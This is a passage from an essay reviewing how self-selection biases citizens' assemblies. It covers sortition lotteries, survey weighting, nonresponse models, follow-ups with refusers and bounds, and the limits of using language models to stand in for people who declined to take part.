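Flanigan and colleagues compared LEXIMIN with the Sortition Foundation's earlier algorithm on ten real panels from six organisations. For one panel of 44, drawn from 161 volunteers, the average chance of selection was 27%. At least one volunteer had a chance of 0.15% or less under the earlier algorithm, while LEXIMIN gave everyone at least 8.6%. The earlier algorithm left some volunteers with almost no chance in nine of the ten cases, and it typically gave almost half of the pool a lower chance than LEXIMIN's minimum. The Sortition Foundation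 switched to LEXIMIN and had used it to select more than 40 panels by June 2021.

This was an improvement for people who had volunteered. It is less useful to an organiser who wants to learn the public's values, because only the quotas correct the pool's imbalance, and only for the traits they cover.

### Choosing at random among all valid panels

*Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) starts from panels rather than individuals, giving every panel that meets the quotas the same probability. Drawing 40 names at random, and redrawing until the quotas are met, would achieve this but take far too long. The paper's algorithm, MAXENTROPY, uses a more efficient method to count the valid panels and sample from them. It selected a panel in 78 of 86 real selection problems supplied by assembly organisers.

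Volunteers' chances of selection were less equal than under LEXIMIN, but the panels contained more distinct combinations of traits. Across 47 of the problems, the lowest chance averaged 3.4%, compared with 8.0% for LEXIMIN and 2.1% for the Sortition Foundation's old algorithm. LEXIMIN usually draws from a fairly small set of panels, and those panels seem less varied than valid panels in general.

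de Azevedo and Gölz also ran a test that bears on traits nobody thought to record. They removed one quota at a time, say the one for age, and calculated how often the selected panels happened to meet it anyway. MAXENTROPY tended to do better. In many cases LEXIMIN never met the missing quota, because none of the panels in its collection did.

But an unrecorded trait that affects who volunteers is a harder problem. MAXENTROPY stays as close to a simple draw from the pool as the quotas permit, so it keeps the pool's skew to the same extent. It usefully avoids adding accidental distortions of its own, but it cannot correct for the reasons people don't volunteer.

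A second version of the algorithm lets organisers specify each volunteer's chance of selection and then chooses as randomly as possible within those limits. de Azevedo and Gölz tested it with the chances that LEXIMIN and a similar method produce. In principle, organisers could enter 1/q chances instead, which would give everyone in the population an equal chance while still meeting strict quotas, where the pool allows it. But this version needs a lot of computation, and with LEXIMIN's chances it succeeded within the time limit for only 48 of the 86 problems.

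### Volunteers who misreport their traits

Any lottery that favours scarce kinds of volunteer also rewards people who pretend to be one of those kinds. In the table above, an older graduate who passes as a young non-graduate roughly quadruples their chance of selection under either lottery. With the British estimates, the most useful lie would raise a person's chance even more, from about 2% to 24%.

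Sortition practitioners whom Baharav and Flanigan consulted say that people sometimes misreport, usually by claiming to belong to a more marginalised group, especially where the claim is difficult to check or awkward to challenge. These people seem to act alone. The evidence is anecdotal, and successful lies are hard to count. When a lie succeeds, a seat meant for a person who rarely volunteers goes to someone from a group that volunteers readily, and the organiser's quota table still shows a perfect match.

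Baharav and Flanigan's compromise rule, Goldilocks, penalises both very high and very low chances of selection. Applied to the four groups above, it would lower the young non-graduates' chance from 26.7% to about 18%, so volunteers would gain less from the most advantageous lie about their group. But it would also lower the chance of the older graduates, the least favoured group, from 6.7% to about 4.4%.

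In seven of nine real pools, Goldilocks came within 10% of both the best possible lowest chance and the best possible highest chance. No rule could guarantee this, because quotas can force a trade-off between the two. LEXIMIN did much worse on high chances in some pools, where its highest chance was up to 3.5 times the best possible. In four of the nine pools, though, the quotas forced at least one volunteer onto every valid panel, so every algorithm had a highest chance of 100% and Goldilocks matched the best possible automatically.

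Baharav and Flanigan then simulated a volunteer who lies about every trait, always claiming the value most underrepresented in the pool, and they enlarged the pool by duplicating it. The liar's gain shrank as the pool grew under Goldilocks, but stayed the same under an algorithm that only maximised the lowest chance of selection. Inviting more people therefore helps against misreporting if the organiser uses a suitable rule, but it doesn't reduce the bias in who volunteers.

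### Members who drop out

Self-selection continues after the lottery. The people who were hardest to recruit also appear to be the least likely to turn up, which limits the benefit of giving them a fair chance of selection. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* compares dropout rates across three assemblies in the United States and 22 in Canada. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people in less permanent housing and people with the least education dropped out more often. Assos and colleagues suggest that a sick child or a cancelled bus is more likely to keep someone away if they have little money to fall back on.

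The 1/q lottery does not account for differences in attendance after selection, because q is the chance of joining the pool. If two volunteers have the same q but one is twice as likely to attend once selected, they have unequal chances of taking part. An organiser could also divide by the chance of attending, but would need to estimate that too.

Organisers often keep alternates, but must choose them before knowing who will be missing. Some select a whole second panel with the same quotas and pay its members to attend the first day. Assos and colleagues instead estimate each member's chance of dropping out by multiplying factors, as Flanigan and colleagues did for volunteering. Organisers know who dropped out of past assemblies and who stayed, so this model, unlike the one for volunteering, can be fitted to both groups. The algorithm simulates 300 possible sets of dropouts and picks the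 alternates who would best restore the quotas on average.

The researchers tested the method on the three American panels, each time estimating dropout from the other two. The estimates fitted the real dropouts well for only one panel, and the method seemed to perform best on that one. A simpler version that assumed everyone was equally likely to drop out did better on the other two, although one of those panels lost only one member and so provided little evidence. Both versions generally did better than choosing alternates by scaled-down quotas. When the researchers assumed that their estimates were correct, half as many alternates as panel members restored the quotas as well as the entire pool did. That result, like the British simulation, depends on the model being accurate.

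The dropout model's poor fit on two of three panels is also a reason to be cautious about q. Its predictions for a new assembly were often wrong even though it was fitted to records of both people who stayed and people who left, and the volunteering model has to be fitted without any records of people who refused. The comparison is imperfect because the dropout data came from very few people and lacked some useful information, such as how far members lived from the venue.

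The algorithm for choosing alternates doesn't use a lottery among volunteers, so if one set of alternates is best, those people are certain to be chosen. Assos and colleagues warn that this could undo the equal chances that earlier methods were designed to provide, and make it easier for people to get chosen by misreporting their traits.

In *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025) try to solve both problems. Their method selects a slightly larger panel from the start, lets the organiser set a minimum and maximum chance of being selected for every volunteer, and guards against errors in the dropout estimates up to a chosen size. It also allows for many people dropping out together, for example because of a storm.

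They tested the new method on data from six Australian assemblies, with simulated dropouts. In all six, the method of Assos and colleagues, adapted to choose a whole panel, gave some volunteers no chance of selection and guaranteed others a seat. The new method avoids this, but making chances nearly equal instead of leaving them unrestricted worsened the largest departure from a quota by 30% to 80% of that quota's upper limit. For a group with at most ten seats, that is three to eight people.

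Gambhir and colleagues also found that, when protecting against bad estimates, overestimating the size of the errors generally did more harm than underestimating it. Their panels usually matched or beat the earlier method when they could include fractions of a person. Once the algorithm rounded these to whole people, the panels missed their quotas by more, particularly where groups were small or the quotas tight.

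## Adjusting the answers with weights, models and bounds

Quotas and lotteries change who sits on the panel. Survey statisticians more often leave the sample as it is and change how much each answer counts, or estimate missing answers. An organiser could do the same with any question that people answer individually, whether on the form volunteers fill in or on a ballot.

All but the crudest of these methods need information from outside the sample. *Pseudo Empirical Likelihood Inference for Non-Probability Survey Samples* (2025) explains that nobody can correct a biased sample of volunteers using the sample alone. The methods differ mainly in what they assume about the people who refused.

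### Weights that assume refusers resemble volunteers

Suppose the organisers of the medical-advice assembly put their question on the form, so that all 364 volunteers answer it. The simplest adjustment is post-stratification, in which the organisers work out the average answer in each group and combine those averages in the groups' true proportions. Each of the 256 graduates in the pool then stands for about 16 recipients, and each of the 108 non-graduates for about 56. The estimate falls from 72.5% to 70%, as it did with an education quota, but the true figure is 48%.

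Weighting by education and opinion together would give 48%. A graduate who held the view would represent 12.5 recipients, and a non-graduate who did not hold it would represent 100. But the organisers would need to know that 2,400 graduates and 2,400 non-graduates hold the view to calculate those weights, and they set out to discover the sum of those two numbers.

Organisers often know the population totals for each trait but not for combinations of traits. Raking adjusts the weights to match the totals for education, then those for age. The second adjustment slightly disturbs the match on education, so the steps are repeated until both match. Like setting separate quotas for age and education, raking can still leave the weighted number of young graduates wrong.

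Inverse-probability weighting multiplies each volunteer's answer by a weight proportional to 1/q. The lottery that favours people unlikely to volunteer applies 1/q to each person's chance of a seat instead, and Flanigan and colleagues describe it as a way of reweighting the pool. Most organisers would have to estimate q from an outside survey, as they would for that lottery. Organisers of the 2023 Austrian assemblies were better placed to estimate it because the statistics office knew the sex, age group and education of everyone it invited. In the medical-advice example, q is 6.4% for graduates and 1.8% for non-graduates, and weighting by 1/q gives 70% again.

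The last method in this family, regression with post-stratification, starts with a model that predicts a person's opinion from their traits. The statistician uses it to estimate opinion for every combination of traits, then weights the estimates by census counts to get an overall figure. This helps when some combinations contain only one or two volunteers, because the model also uses data from similar groups. *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling* (2007) advises including "everything that affects sample selection or nonresponse" among the traits, but an organiser cannot do this fully if some reasons for refusing were never recorded.

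All four methods work only if refusal is ignorable. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the political scientists Prosser and Mellon, who write that weighting relies on the assumption that "respondents mirror non-respondents within weighting categories". They add that survey researchers have long known this and that pollsters typically weight anyway, although response rates in recent American election polls have often been below 2%.

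Organisers can make the assumption more plausible by recording more relevant traits. *Survey Statistics* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, discusses a proposal to weight political polls by past vote and interest in politics as well as the usual demographics. An assembly on AI could ask volunteers how often they use AI and how far they trust the companies that make it. Weighting by these traits requires population figures, which can be hard to find. Election officials publish how many people voted for each candidate, but figures for political interest come from surveys that many people refuse to answer, as the post acknowledges. Figures for attitudes to AI have the same weakness.

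### What weighting costs in precision

Unequal weights make an estimate less precise, because it depends heavily on a few people. The statistician Leslie Kish's formula measures the loss as an effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Suppose an assembly has 100 members, of whom 20 have a weight of 3 and 80 have a weight of 0.5. The weights add up to 100, and their squares add up to 20 × 9 + 80 × 0.25 = 200, so the effective sample size is 100² / 200 = 50. The margin of error for an evenly split question grows from about 10 points to 14. Statisticians often cap the largest weights to limit this loss of precision, but capping leaves the groups that needed those weights under-represented.

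Kish's formula measures only the precision lost to unequal weights, so it can make a biased result look reliable. Weighting the medical-advice pool by education reduces its effective size from 364 to about 253, which implies a margin of error of less than 6 points, but the actual error is 22 points.

### How weighted surveys compare with the truth

The US vaccine surveys of 2021 are a well-known test of weighting because health authorities counted the doses. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared three surveys with the official count of adults who had received a first dose.

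| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per wave | 4 points |

All three figures are for weighted results. The Facebook survey did not weight by education, and people without a degree remained under-represented by nearly 20 points. Better weights might not have solved the problem, since the Census Bureau did weight by education and race and its survey was still 14 points too high. The Bureau's weights were also very unequal, and by Kish's formula they cut 75,000 responses to the equivalent of about 16,000. When Bradley and colleagues also allowed for bias, the effective size fell by more than 99%. For the Facebook survey in April, it was below 10.

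The small survey did best, apparently because of how it recruited. Ipsos drew its panel from a random sample of addresses and supplied tablets and internet access to people who had none. Its respondents matched the population on education even before weighting, so the sample needed little correction. A minipublic's organisers also start from a random sample of addresses, but with an acceptance rate of 4% they lose most of that advantage.

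Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) details the comparison of opt-in and randomly recruited panels mentioned earlier. After weighting, the average error across 28 benchmarks was 5.8 points for the opt-in samples and 2.6 for the randomly recruited ones. The randomly recruited panels did well on most questions, but all three overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points. Weights that worked for smoking and home ownership did not remove the surplus of civically active people. This is worrying for minipublics, because voting is probably the benchmark most similar to joining an assembly.

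The same panels were still accurate about which candidate people voted for. A surplus of active citizens therefore distorts the answers only to political questions on which active citizens differ from everyone else. An organiser would need some evidence of whether active citizens differ on the assembly's question.

Opt-in samples can also include people who answer dishonestly, a problem that weighting can conceal. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports on a survey of 11,114 American adults just after the November 2024 election, weighted by age, sex, education, race and region. Ten percent said they had visited the International Space Station, so some respondents were plainly not answering honestly. With everyone included, Donald Trump and Kamala Harris were tied, which was only 2 points off the real margin. Removing the people who failed such trap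 questions put Harris 3 points ahead, and screening the sample with a commercial service put her 6 points ahead.

Cleaning the data made the headline result worse. According to Mercer, genuine respondents leaned too far towards Harris, while bogus ones tended to say they had voted for the winner, so the two errors had largely cancelled out. Cleaning also raised estimated turnout among registered voters from 84% to 87%, although a better estimate was about 77%. A developer who surveys an opt-in panel about AI could easily have both kinds of error, and would have no election result to check the answers against.

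Weighting often helps a little. Rohr, Silber and Felderer (2025), in *Comparing the Accuracy of Univariate, Bivariate, and Multivariate Estimates*, compared eight German surveys with official statistics and a high-quality face-to-face survey. Adjustment somewhat improved the samples that had not been randomly recruited. Those samples were clearly worse than the randomly recruited ones at estimating percentages, but the gap was smaller for relationships between variables. An organiser's finding that frequent users of AI are more relaxed about medical advice may therefore be more reliable than an estimate of how many people are relaxed about it. Langer (2026), in the conference talk *Opt-in Online Research*, lists eight studies in which adjustment did not consistently improve opt-in samples. Langer runs a survey research firm and is critical of opt-in panels, but the list is consistent with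 the tests above.

### Selection models

If refusal is non-ignorable, a statistician has to model how opinion affects willingness to answer. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) finds abundant evidence of the problem in samples of this kind, but few methods that deal with it.

The oldest approach is the selection model, which the economist James Heckman set out in the 1970s. It has one equation for whether a person responds and another for what they think. Each equation has an unmeasured part, and the model allows the two parts to be correlated. If the correlation is zero, refusal is ignorable. If it is positive, people who hold the view respond more readily than others with the same recorded traits, and the model lowers its estimate of support.

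Nobody has the refusers' opinions, so the data alone may fit very different correlations between opinion and willingness to answer. Bailey (2025), in *Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments*, gives the example of a poll that finds 40% approval for a politician. True approval might be 60% if people who approve are reluctant to answer, or 20% if they are eager to. A selection model can choose between these possibilities by assuming that the unmeasured influences on opinion and on answering follow a bell curve, but Bailey notes that such models perform poorly when they rely on that assumption alone.

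Lafférs et al. (2026), in *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data*, take their extra information from the respondents themselves. They applied a selection model to the 2024 American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey that about two thirds of the people sampled did not answer. They used respondents' ratings of the interview to measure willingness to take part. The estimated correlation between willingness and opinion ranged from about zero to 0.5, depending on the question. On one question it was 0.14, and the adjustment moved the results only modestly towards the answer that things had "gotten worse".

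An assembly's organisers could collect similar information by asking volunteers how close they came to declining. They would then have to use the views of people who hesitated before accepting to estimate the views of people who threw the letter away. That is a large extrapolation even in a survey that a third of people answer, and in an assembly with a 4% acceptance rate it would account for nearly all of the result.

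### Randomly assigned payments

Organisers can learn more about refusers by experimenting with the invitation. If they offer payment to a random half of recipients, the two halves hold the same opinions on average, so any difference in opinion between the volunteers from each half must come from the payment's effect on who volunteered.

In the medical-advice example, suppose 5,000 recipients get the ordinary letter and 5,000 get one that offers payment. The ordinary letter brings in 182 people, of whom 132 hold the view. If the payment adds 5 percentage points to everyone's chance of joining, the letter offering it brings in 432 people, of whom 252 hold the view. Of the 250 extra volunteers, 120 hold the view, which is 48%, the true figure. The extra volunteers are a fair sample of the recipients because the payment raised everyone's chance of joining by the same amount.

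But the payment might instead double everyone's chance of volunteering. The paid letter would then bring in 364 people, 264 of them supporters, and the extra volunteers would be 72.5% supporters, just like the rest. The payment would again have worked "equally well", but the organisers would have learned nothing about the bias. The method therefore depends on which sense of "equally" applies, and the organisers can't tell that from the volunteers' answers.

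In the version Bailey uses, the payment must multiply everyone's odds of responding by the same factor, whatever their opinion. The odds are the chance of responding divided by the chance of not responding. When about half of people respond, this method can reveal a good deal. When few do, multiplying the odds is almost the same as multiplying the chance, so the mix of opinions barely changes. If a payment doubled everyone's odds in the example, the share of supporters would fall only from 72.5% to 71.8%. Random variation could easily produce a difference of 8 points between pools of this size, and the organisers would have to send more than a million letters to detect the real difference of 0.7 points. The technique is therefore much less promising for assemblies than for surveys, unless an organiser can raise acceptance far above the usual level.

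Bailey applied the method to a survey of American adults in 2019. The method estimated support for Trump in the Midwest to be 10 points higher than ordinary weighting did, and its results suggested that weighting had exaggerated turnout. Bailey's earlier analysis of a 2019 survey, *Nonignorable Nonresponse in Political Surveys* (2024), found that Democrats who responded were much more liberal on race than Democrats who did not. The pattern was strong among white Democrats and absent among others. If that is right, a quota for party supporters could fill a panel's Democratic seats with people whose views on race were unusual for Democrats.

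No official count of Trump's approval existed to check these results against, and the assumption may not hold. Bailey acknowledges that if a payment appealed mainly to one side, the model would account for the change incorrectly and might do worse than ordinary weighting.

To use this method, an organiser would have to record which offer each recipient received, who joined and what they thought before the assembly began. Bechtold and colleagues randomised the letters for the Austrian assemblies, but varied the wording rather than the payment. Their "voice" letter promised a hearing to people who are seldom heard, so it could well have appealed more to people with certain opinions, which would violate the method's assumptions. Spada and Peixoto call for dedicated research on incentives in minipublics, partly because large payments might introduce biases of their own.

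### Records of reminders

Organisers who send reminders can also compare the people who reply to the first letter with those who reply only to the second. If the two groups differ, the people who never reply may differ even more from the first group.

In *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on a question with a known answer. After the 2020 election, the American National Election Study posted a questionnaire to 8,000 addresses and wrote again to people who had not replied. Of those who answered the first mailing, 87.9% said they had voted, compared with 81.9% of those who answered later. The official turnout implies that 42.4% of people who never replied had voted.

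The late responders were far more like the early ones than like the refusers, so an organiser who treated late volunteers as stand-ins for refusers would correct very little of the bias. Li and colleagues instead assume that voting raises the odds of replying by the same factor at each of the first two contacts. They estimate that factor from the fall in turnout between early and late responders, then use it to estimate turnout among people who never replied.

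| Method | Estimated turnout |
|---|---|
| Answers as given | 86.2% |
| Weighting by recorded traits | 80.6% |
| Treating refusers as late responders | 84.2% |
| Stable effect of voting, with weighting | 66.5% |
| Stable effect of voting, with imputation | 61.1% |
| Official figure | 66.4% |

This is the most encouraging test of a non-ignorable method here, but the best estimate was close to the truth partly by luck. That estimate's 95% interval runs from 55% to 78%. The version that filled in the missing answers instead of weighting had an interval from 47% to 75%. An organiser who accepted the method could rule out the raw figure of 86%, but could not estimate turnout to within ten points.

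The key assumption also cannot be tested with the survey data alone. Li and colleagues note that it would fail if some people always reply to a first letter, or if interest in politics changed between mailings. Their estimates did not change dramatically when they allowed for moderate departures from the assumption.

An assembly's organisers would only need to record which letter or call each volunteer responded to, and how many people they contacted each time. Recruiters for Belgium's G1000 called back people who hesitated, so they could have collected these records. But a low acceptance rate weakens this method, just as it weakens randomised payments. If a second letter in the medical-advice example worked just like the first, supporters would make up 71.7% of the people it brought in, compared with 72.5% for the first, a difference too small to detect in a pool of a few hundred.

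### Asking the people who refused

The most direct remedy is to ask refusers what they think. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* suggests that pollsters combine follow-up studies of nonrespondents with election results to learn how these people tend to differ from respondents. Assemblies have no election results to use, but they can still follow up with refusers, since someone who will not give up three weekends may answer one question by telephone.

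In the medical-advice example, 47.1% of the 9,636 people who refused hold the view. If the organisers picked 200 of them at random and all 200 answered, combining their answers with those of the pool would give an estimate of about 48%, with a margin of error of 7 points. This would remove most of the error from self-selection, which sending 300,000 more letters would not reduce.

In practice, many of the 200 would refuse again. If half did, the organisers would still have to make assumptions about that half, but the group whose views were unknown would shrink from 96% of recipients to about 48%. Even the American turnout survey, which was designed to study nonresponse and offered some people visible cash, got no reply from more than half of its sample, and its answers overstated turnout by about 20 points.

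Some organisers have the views of people who decline because they invite people who have just answered a survey, as in deliberative polls and the Citizens' Assembly on Brexit. For other assemblies, Jacquet's interviews with Belgian refusers cannot substitute for such survey data because they do not provide percentages.

A short follow-up seems the best use of an organiser's money among the methods for non-ignorable refusal. It requires a way to reach recipients again, which is easy with a population register and harder with a list of addresses. Organisers should ask the same question that volunteers answer on their form, and ask it before the assembly's conclusions are in the news.

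### Trying out different assumptions

An organiser with no data on people who refused can still calculate how strong the self-selection would have to be to overturn a result. Suppose that within each education group, people who hold a given view are r times as likely to volunteer as people who do not. If a share s of a group's volunteers hold the view, the share in the whole group is s / (s + r(1 − s)). Weighting the shares for graduates and non-graduates by each group's true proportion of the population gives a different estimate of public support for each value of r.

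| How much more willing supporters are (r) | Estimated public support |
|---|---|
| Half as willing | 82% |
| Equally willing | 70% |
| 1.5 times | 61% |
| Twice | 54% |
| Three times | 44% |

Ordinary weighting corresponds to the second row. The majority disappears once supporters are about 2.4 times as willing to take part as other people. In the example, the true ratio is 2 among graduates and 3 among non-graduates, so a careful organiser would have been right to doubt the majority.

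Real assemblies give some idea of which rows are plausible. The ratio was about 2 for views on the distribution of wealth at the Good Council, and more than 20 for climate concern at Climate Assembly UK, though people unconcerned about climate are an extreme group. A ratio of 2 or 3 on a question about AI would therefore be unsurprising. An organiser who reports 70% support might reasonably add that support among the public would be 54% if supporters were twice as willing as others to take part.

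This kind of sensitivity analysis produces more than one answer, and an organiser could choose a flattering range for r. But readers can see the disputed assumption, and the analysis requires only the volunteers' answers and recorded traits.

### Worst-case bounds

The most cautious approach makes no assumption about refusers. Of the 10,000 recipients in the example, 264 are known to hold the view and 100 are known not to. Support is therefore 2.6% if none of the 9,636 refusers holds the view and 99% if all of them do. Without further assumptions, the organisers can conclude only that support among the recipients lies between these bounds.

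Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, want pollsters to build this uncertainty into the margin they publish. They take the midpoint between the bounds as the estimate and calculate its largest possible typical error. If a is the response rate and N is the number of people who respond:

total margin of error = ½ × √(a² / N + (1 − a)²)

The first term inside the square root comes from chance and shrinks as the number of respondents grows. The second comes from refusal and shrinks only as the response rate rises. For the medical-advice pool, a is 0.0364 and N is 364, so the total margin is 48 points. It would still be about 25 points with a 50% response rate, and about 5 points with a 90% rate.

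The midpoint in the example is 50.8%, which is much closer to the truth than the weighted estimate of 70%, but only by coincidence. When 96% of people refuse, the midpoint is always close to 50%, whatever the volunteers think.

These bounds show how much of a published percentage depends on assumptions, though they are too wide to guide a decision, and almost nobody believes that every refuser disagrees with the volunteers. If fewer than half of the people invited join, even unanimous answers from the volunteers cannot prove that a majority of those invited agree. An organiser needs only the number of people invited and the volunteers' answers to calculate the bounds, but about half the entries in the OECD database lack even an acceptance rate.

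### Language models as stand-ins for refusers

A language model could supply an answer for each person who refused. Statisticians would call this imputation, and it is an old technique. In the form Bailey sets out, the estimate is the average over everyone of the real answers where they exist and predicted ones where they do not:

estimate = (sum of the volunteers' answers + sum of the predicted answers for refusers) / number of recipients

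A model that learns from the volunteers and knows each refuser's education will predict that 75% of refusing graduates and 66.7% of refusing non-graduates hold the view. This gives an estimate of 70%, the same as weighting. Because the predictions come from the volunteers' answers, they add no new information about the 9,636 people who refused. But the organisers would have 10,000 answers instead of 364, and might be tempted to report a margin of error of 1 point.

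A model trained on a huge amount of other text might contain information about refusers that the volunteers' answers do not. But people who avoid surveys and meetings may also write less about politics online, and an organiser cannot tell from the predictions whether they are adjusted for that. The only real test is to compare the predictions with the answers of actual refusers, and an organiser who has enough of those answers hardly needs the predictions.

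Research on AI systems that speak for absent people gives some reason for caution. In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) built a public website where AI agents join discussions on their users' behalf. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes. It can then write opinions on new topics, either without consulting the user or after interviewing them again about the topic.

The agents' opinions were more alike when they wrote from their notes alone (average text similarity of 0.745, where 1 is the maximum) than when they wrote after an interview on the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions, and opinions from agents hosted elsewhere, which presumably used a wider range of models, were just as uniform. Low and colleagues suspect that the opinions reflect the models' own leanings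 on a topic rather than the agents' information about their users.

The similar opinions may still be accurate, since the users may have agreed with one another more than people do in general. Only 33 opinions came from interviews on the topic, and the users who gave those interviews may have been unusual. Low and colleagues also cite Jarrett and colleagues (2025) as showing that current models can approximate the part a person would have played in finding a consensus. So an agent may represent someone reasonably well if that person has explained their views to it.

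Refusers have not explained their views to anyone, though, so an organiser would usually have to simulate each of them from only a postcode, and perhaps an age and sex. If agents given a page of notes about a real person tend to write the same thing, agents given three facts will probably do so even more. Simulated refusers might help organisers think of arguments that nobody in the room has made, but their answers should not count towards a percentage until someone has checked them against those of real refusers on a similar question.

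Some respondents in ordinary opt-in surveys may be language models. Langer cites a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues that found signs of AI bots in 6% to 20% of cases on most of the panels it examined, and in 41% on one. A developer who surveys such a panel about how AI should behave could unknowingly collect answers generated by AI.

### Ballots and jointly written texts

Organisers can apply any of these adjustments to answers that people give individually. They work best on the pool's answers, because the pool is larger than the panel and organisers have not yet altered its make-up. Weighting a panel by education achieves nothing if a quota has already fixed the number of graduates.

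Organisers could also weight the final ballots. In Snohomish County, where one proposal fell just short of the threshold, even mild weights might have changed the outcome. But members there voted anonymously, and weighting the result would require linking each ballot to the voter's traits. In a group of 29, that could reveal how individuals voted.

Weighting also raises an objection of principle. Spada and Peixoto point out that a minipublic decides democratically, with an equal vote for each member. Counting one member's vote three times and another's as half a vote would require a fundamental change in what people accept as legitimate. They mention that some Brazilian cities gave extra weight to the preferences of groups traditionally excluded by governments, and report that cities are phasing such systems out. An organiser could avoid part of this objection by letting the equal vote decide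 and publishing the weighted figure beside it as an estimate of public opinion.

Weights can adjust members' votes but not the text they vote on. Members draft each recommendation together, and a single sentence may combine one person's worry with another's wording and a third person's objection, so a statistician cannot later double the influence of non-graduates' contributions. If nobody who distrusts AI companies was in the room, the draft may lack a safeguard that such a person would have demanded, and weighting the votes cannot add it.

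## From members' opinions to the panel's conclusions

Comparing members with the population, even on their opinions, shows only how representative the panel is before it starts work. Spada and Peixoto therefore distinguish two kinds of representativeness. Input representativeness is how closely members' views before the discussion match the population's. Output representativeness is how closely the panel's conclusion matches what the population would conclude after the same process.

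An organiser can estimate how members' opinions differ from the public's by asking members and a good sample of the public the same questions before the assembly begins. Nobody can observe how the panel's conclusions differ from those the whole population would reach through an assembly, because no country has put its whole population through one.

A panel whose members start out with the same spread of opinion as the public may still reach a different conclusion from the one the public would have reached. Imagine two panels of 40 that both match the public on whether an AI system should refuse to give medical advice, with 19 members in favour of refusal and 21 against. One includes a nurse whose patient nearly died after following a chatbot's advice, and it ends with 30 in favour. The other includes a man who called an ambulance in time because a chatbot told him to, and it ends with 12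 in favour. At most one of these panels can have reached the public's conclusion. A panel that starts out skewed could still reach it if the evidence was strong enough to persuade almost anyone.

### Why one panel is a sample of one

In a survey, people answer separately, so 400 answers contain far more information than 40. Members of an assembly influence one another, so their final votes are no longer independent. Spada and Peixoto compare a minipublic to one group in a clustered trial, an experiment that gives a treatment to whole groups, such as schools, instead of to individuals. If researchers test a new reading course in a single school, they cannot tell how much of the result is due to the course and how much to the school, however many pupils it has.

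Suppose m panels of n members each discuss the same question, and the organisers average the results. Let σ be the standard deviation of individual opinions, and τ the standard deviation of the panels' results that comes from what happens in each room, such as a persuasive member or a poor facilitator. Then:

typical error = √(τ² / m + σ² / (m × n))

With opinion evenly split, σ is 50 points. If τ were 8 points, a number chosen only for illustration, the typical errors would be:

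| Design | Total members | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| One panel of 40 | 40 | 11.2 points |
| One panel of 400 | 400 | 8.4 points |
| Ten panels of 40 | 400 | 3.6 points |

Making a single panel ten times larger reduces only the second term, while running ten panels reduces both terms. The real value of τ for citizens' assemblies is unknown, because organisers rarely run the same assembly twice. Spada and Peixoto know of no design that combines several independent minipublics. They leave open whether group effects would be small in a simple process with a very large sample, such as a big deliberative poll.

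One suggestion is to recruit a large representative sample and divide it at random into smaller groups. Combining the results is fairly easy when every group rates the same list of options, but much harder when each group writes its own proposals. If 100 groups of ten people each wrote one proposal, and every group then had to discuss them all, each would have 100 proposals to consider.

Parallel panels, like larger pools, do nothing about self-selection. If the same kinds of people refuse to join all ten panels, agreement between them will only make a skewed result look more reliable.

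### Missing votes and missing arguments

When people stay away from an assembly, the panel loses their votes and also anything they would have said to change other members' minds, and the second loss can affect the result much more than the first.

Suppose 5% of adults rely on a chatbot for medical advice because they have trouble getting to a doctor, and these people are a fifth as likely as other adults to volunteer. On average, a representative panel of 40 would include two of them, and a panel drawn from the volunteers would include 0.4. About two thirds of the volunteer panels would have none. The average loss is only 1.6 votes. But if one such person could have persuaded ten other members that a refusal rule would do harm, a panel with none of these people would have ten more votes for the rule.

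Spada and Peixoto give a more extreme example, in which the missing people would have persuaded the entire group to choose option B. Without them, the group overwhelmingly chooses option A.

Some evidence suggests that what members say aloud matters. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) reports that the support people expressed during discussions strongly predicted how their group's opinion later shifted, especially when they justified their positions well. This is a correlation, so speakers may partly have been voicing a change that was already under way. The novelty of their arguments did not strengthen the correlation, which suggests that an absent member's argument would not carry extra weight merely because nobody else had thought of it.

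Organisers can supply some missing arguments through briefings and witnesses. For example, a doctor from a remote area could tell the panel about patients who depend on chatbots. But the organisers would have to know that this argument was missing, and choosing the witnesses gives them influence over the panel. Elstub and Khoban, in *Citizens' assemblies*, cite research finding that the information members receive influences their opinions more than any other part of the process. Many assemblies have a balanced advisory board to oversee the choice of witnesses, a safeguard that Elstub and Khoban consider essential but insufficient.

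### Lafont's objection and Fishkin's reply

Even a perfectly recruited panel may not represent the public's views once its members have changed their minds. The philosopher Cristina Lafont (2017) makes this objection in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* Supporters of minipublics want random selection to make the panel a mirror of the people, and deliberation to act as a filter that turns raw opinions into considered ones. Lafont argues that the filter undermines the mirror, because members who have studied an issue for days have become more like experts on it than like the people they are meant to reflect.

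If 70% of both the public and the members favour a policy at the start, but only 30% of the members favour it at the end, the panel ends up disagreeing with most of the public. Lafont thinks that presenting its conclusion as the voice of the people would be "usurpation". She assumes for the sake of argument that the sampling has worked, so better recruitment would not answer her objection.

She also doubts that individual citizens have reason to trust a panel's majority. On a divisive question, the members who lost the vote heard the same evidence and discussed it for just as long. Citizens who were not there cannot know which side they would have joined unless they find out whether the majority shares their values, and by then they are relying on their own judgement rather than the panel's.

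Lafont argues against giving minipublics the power to make binding decisions. She would welcome minorities using them to challenge majority opinion, because when a panel's members change their minds, everyone else has a reason to reconsider the question.

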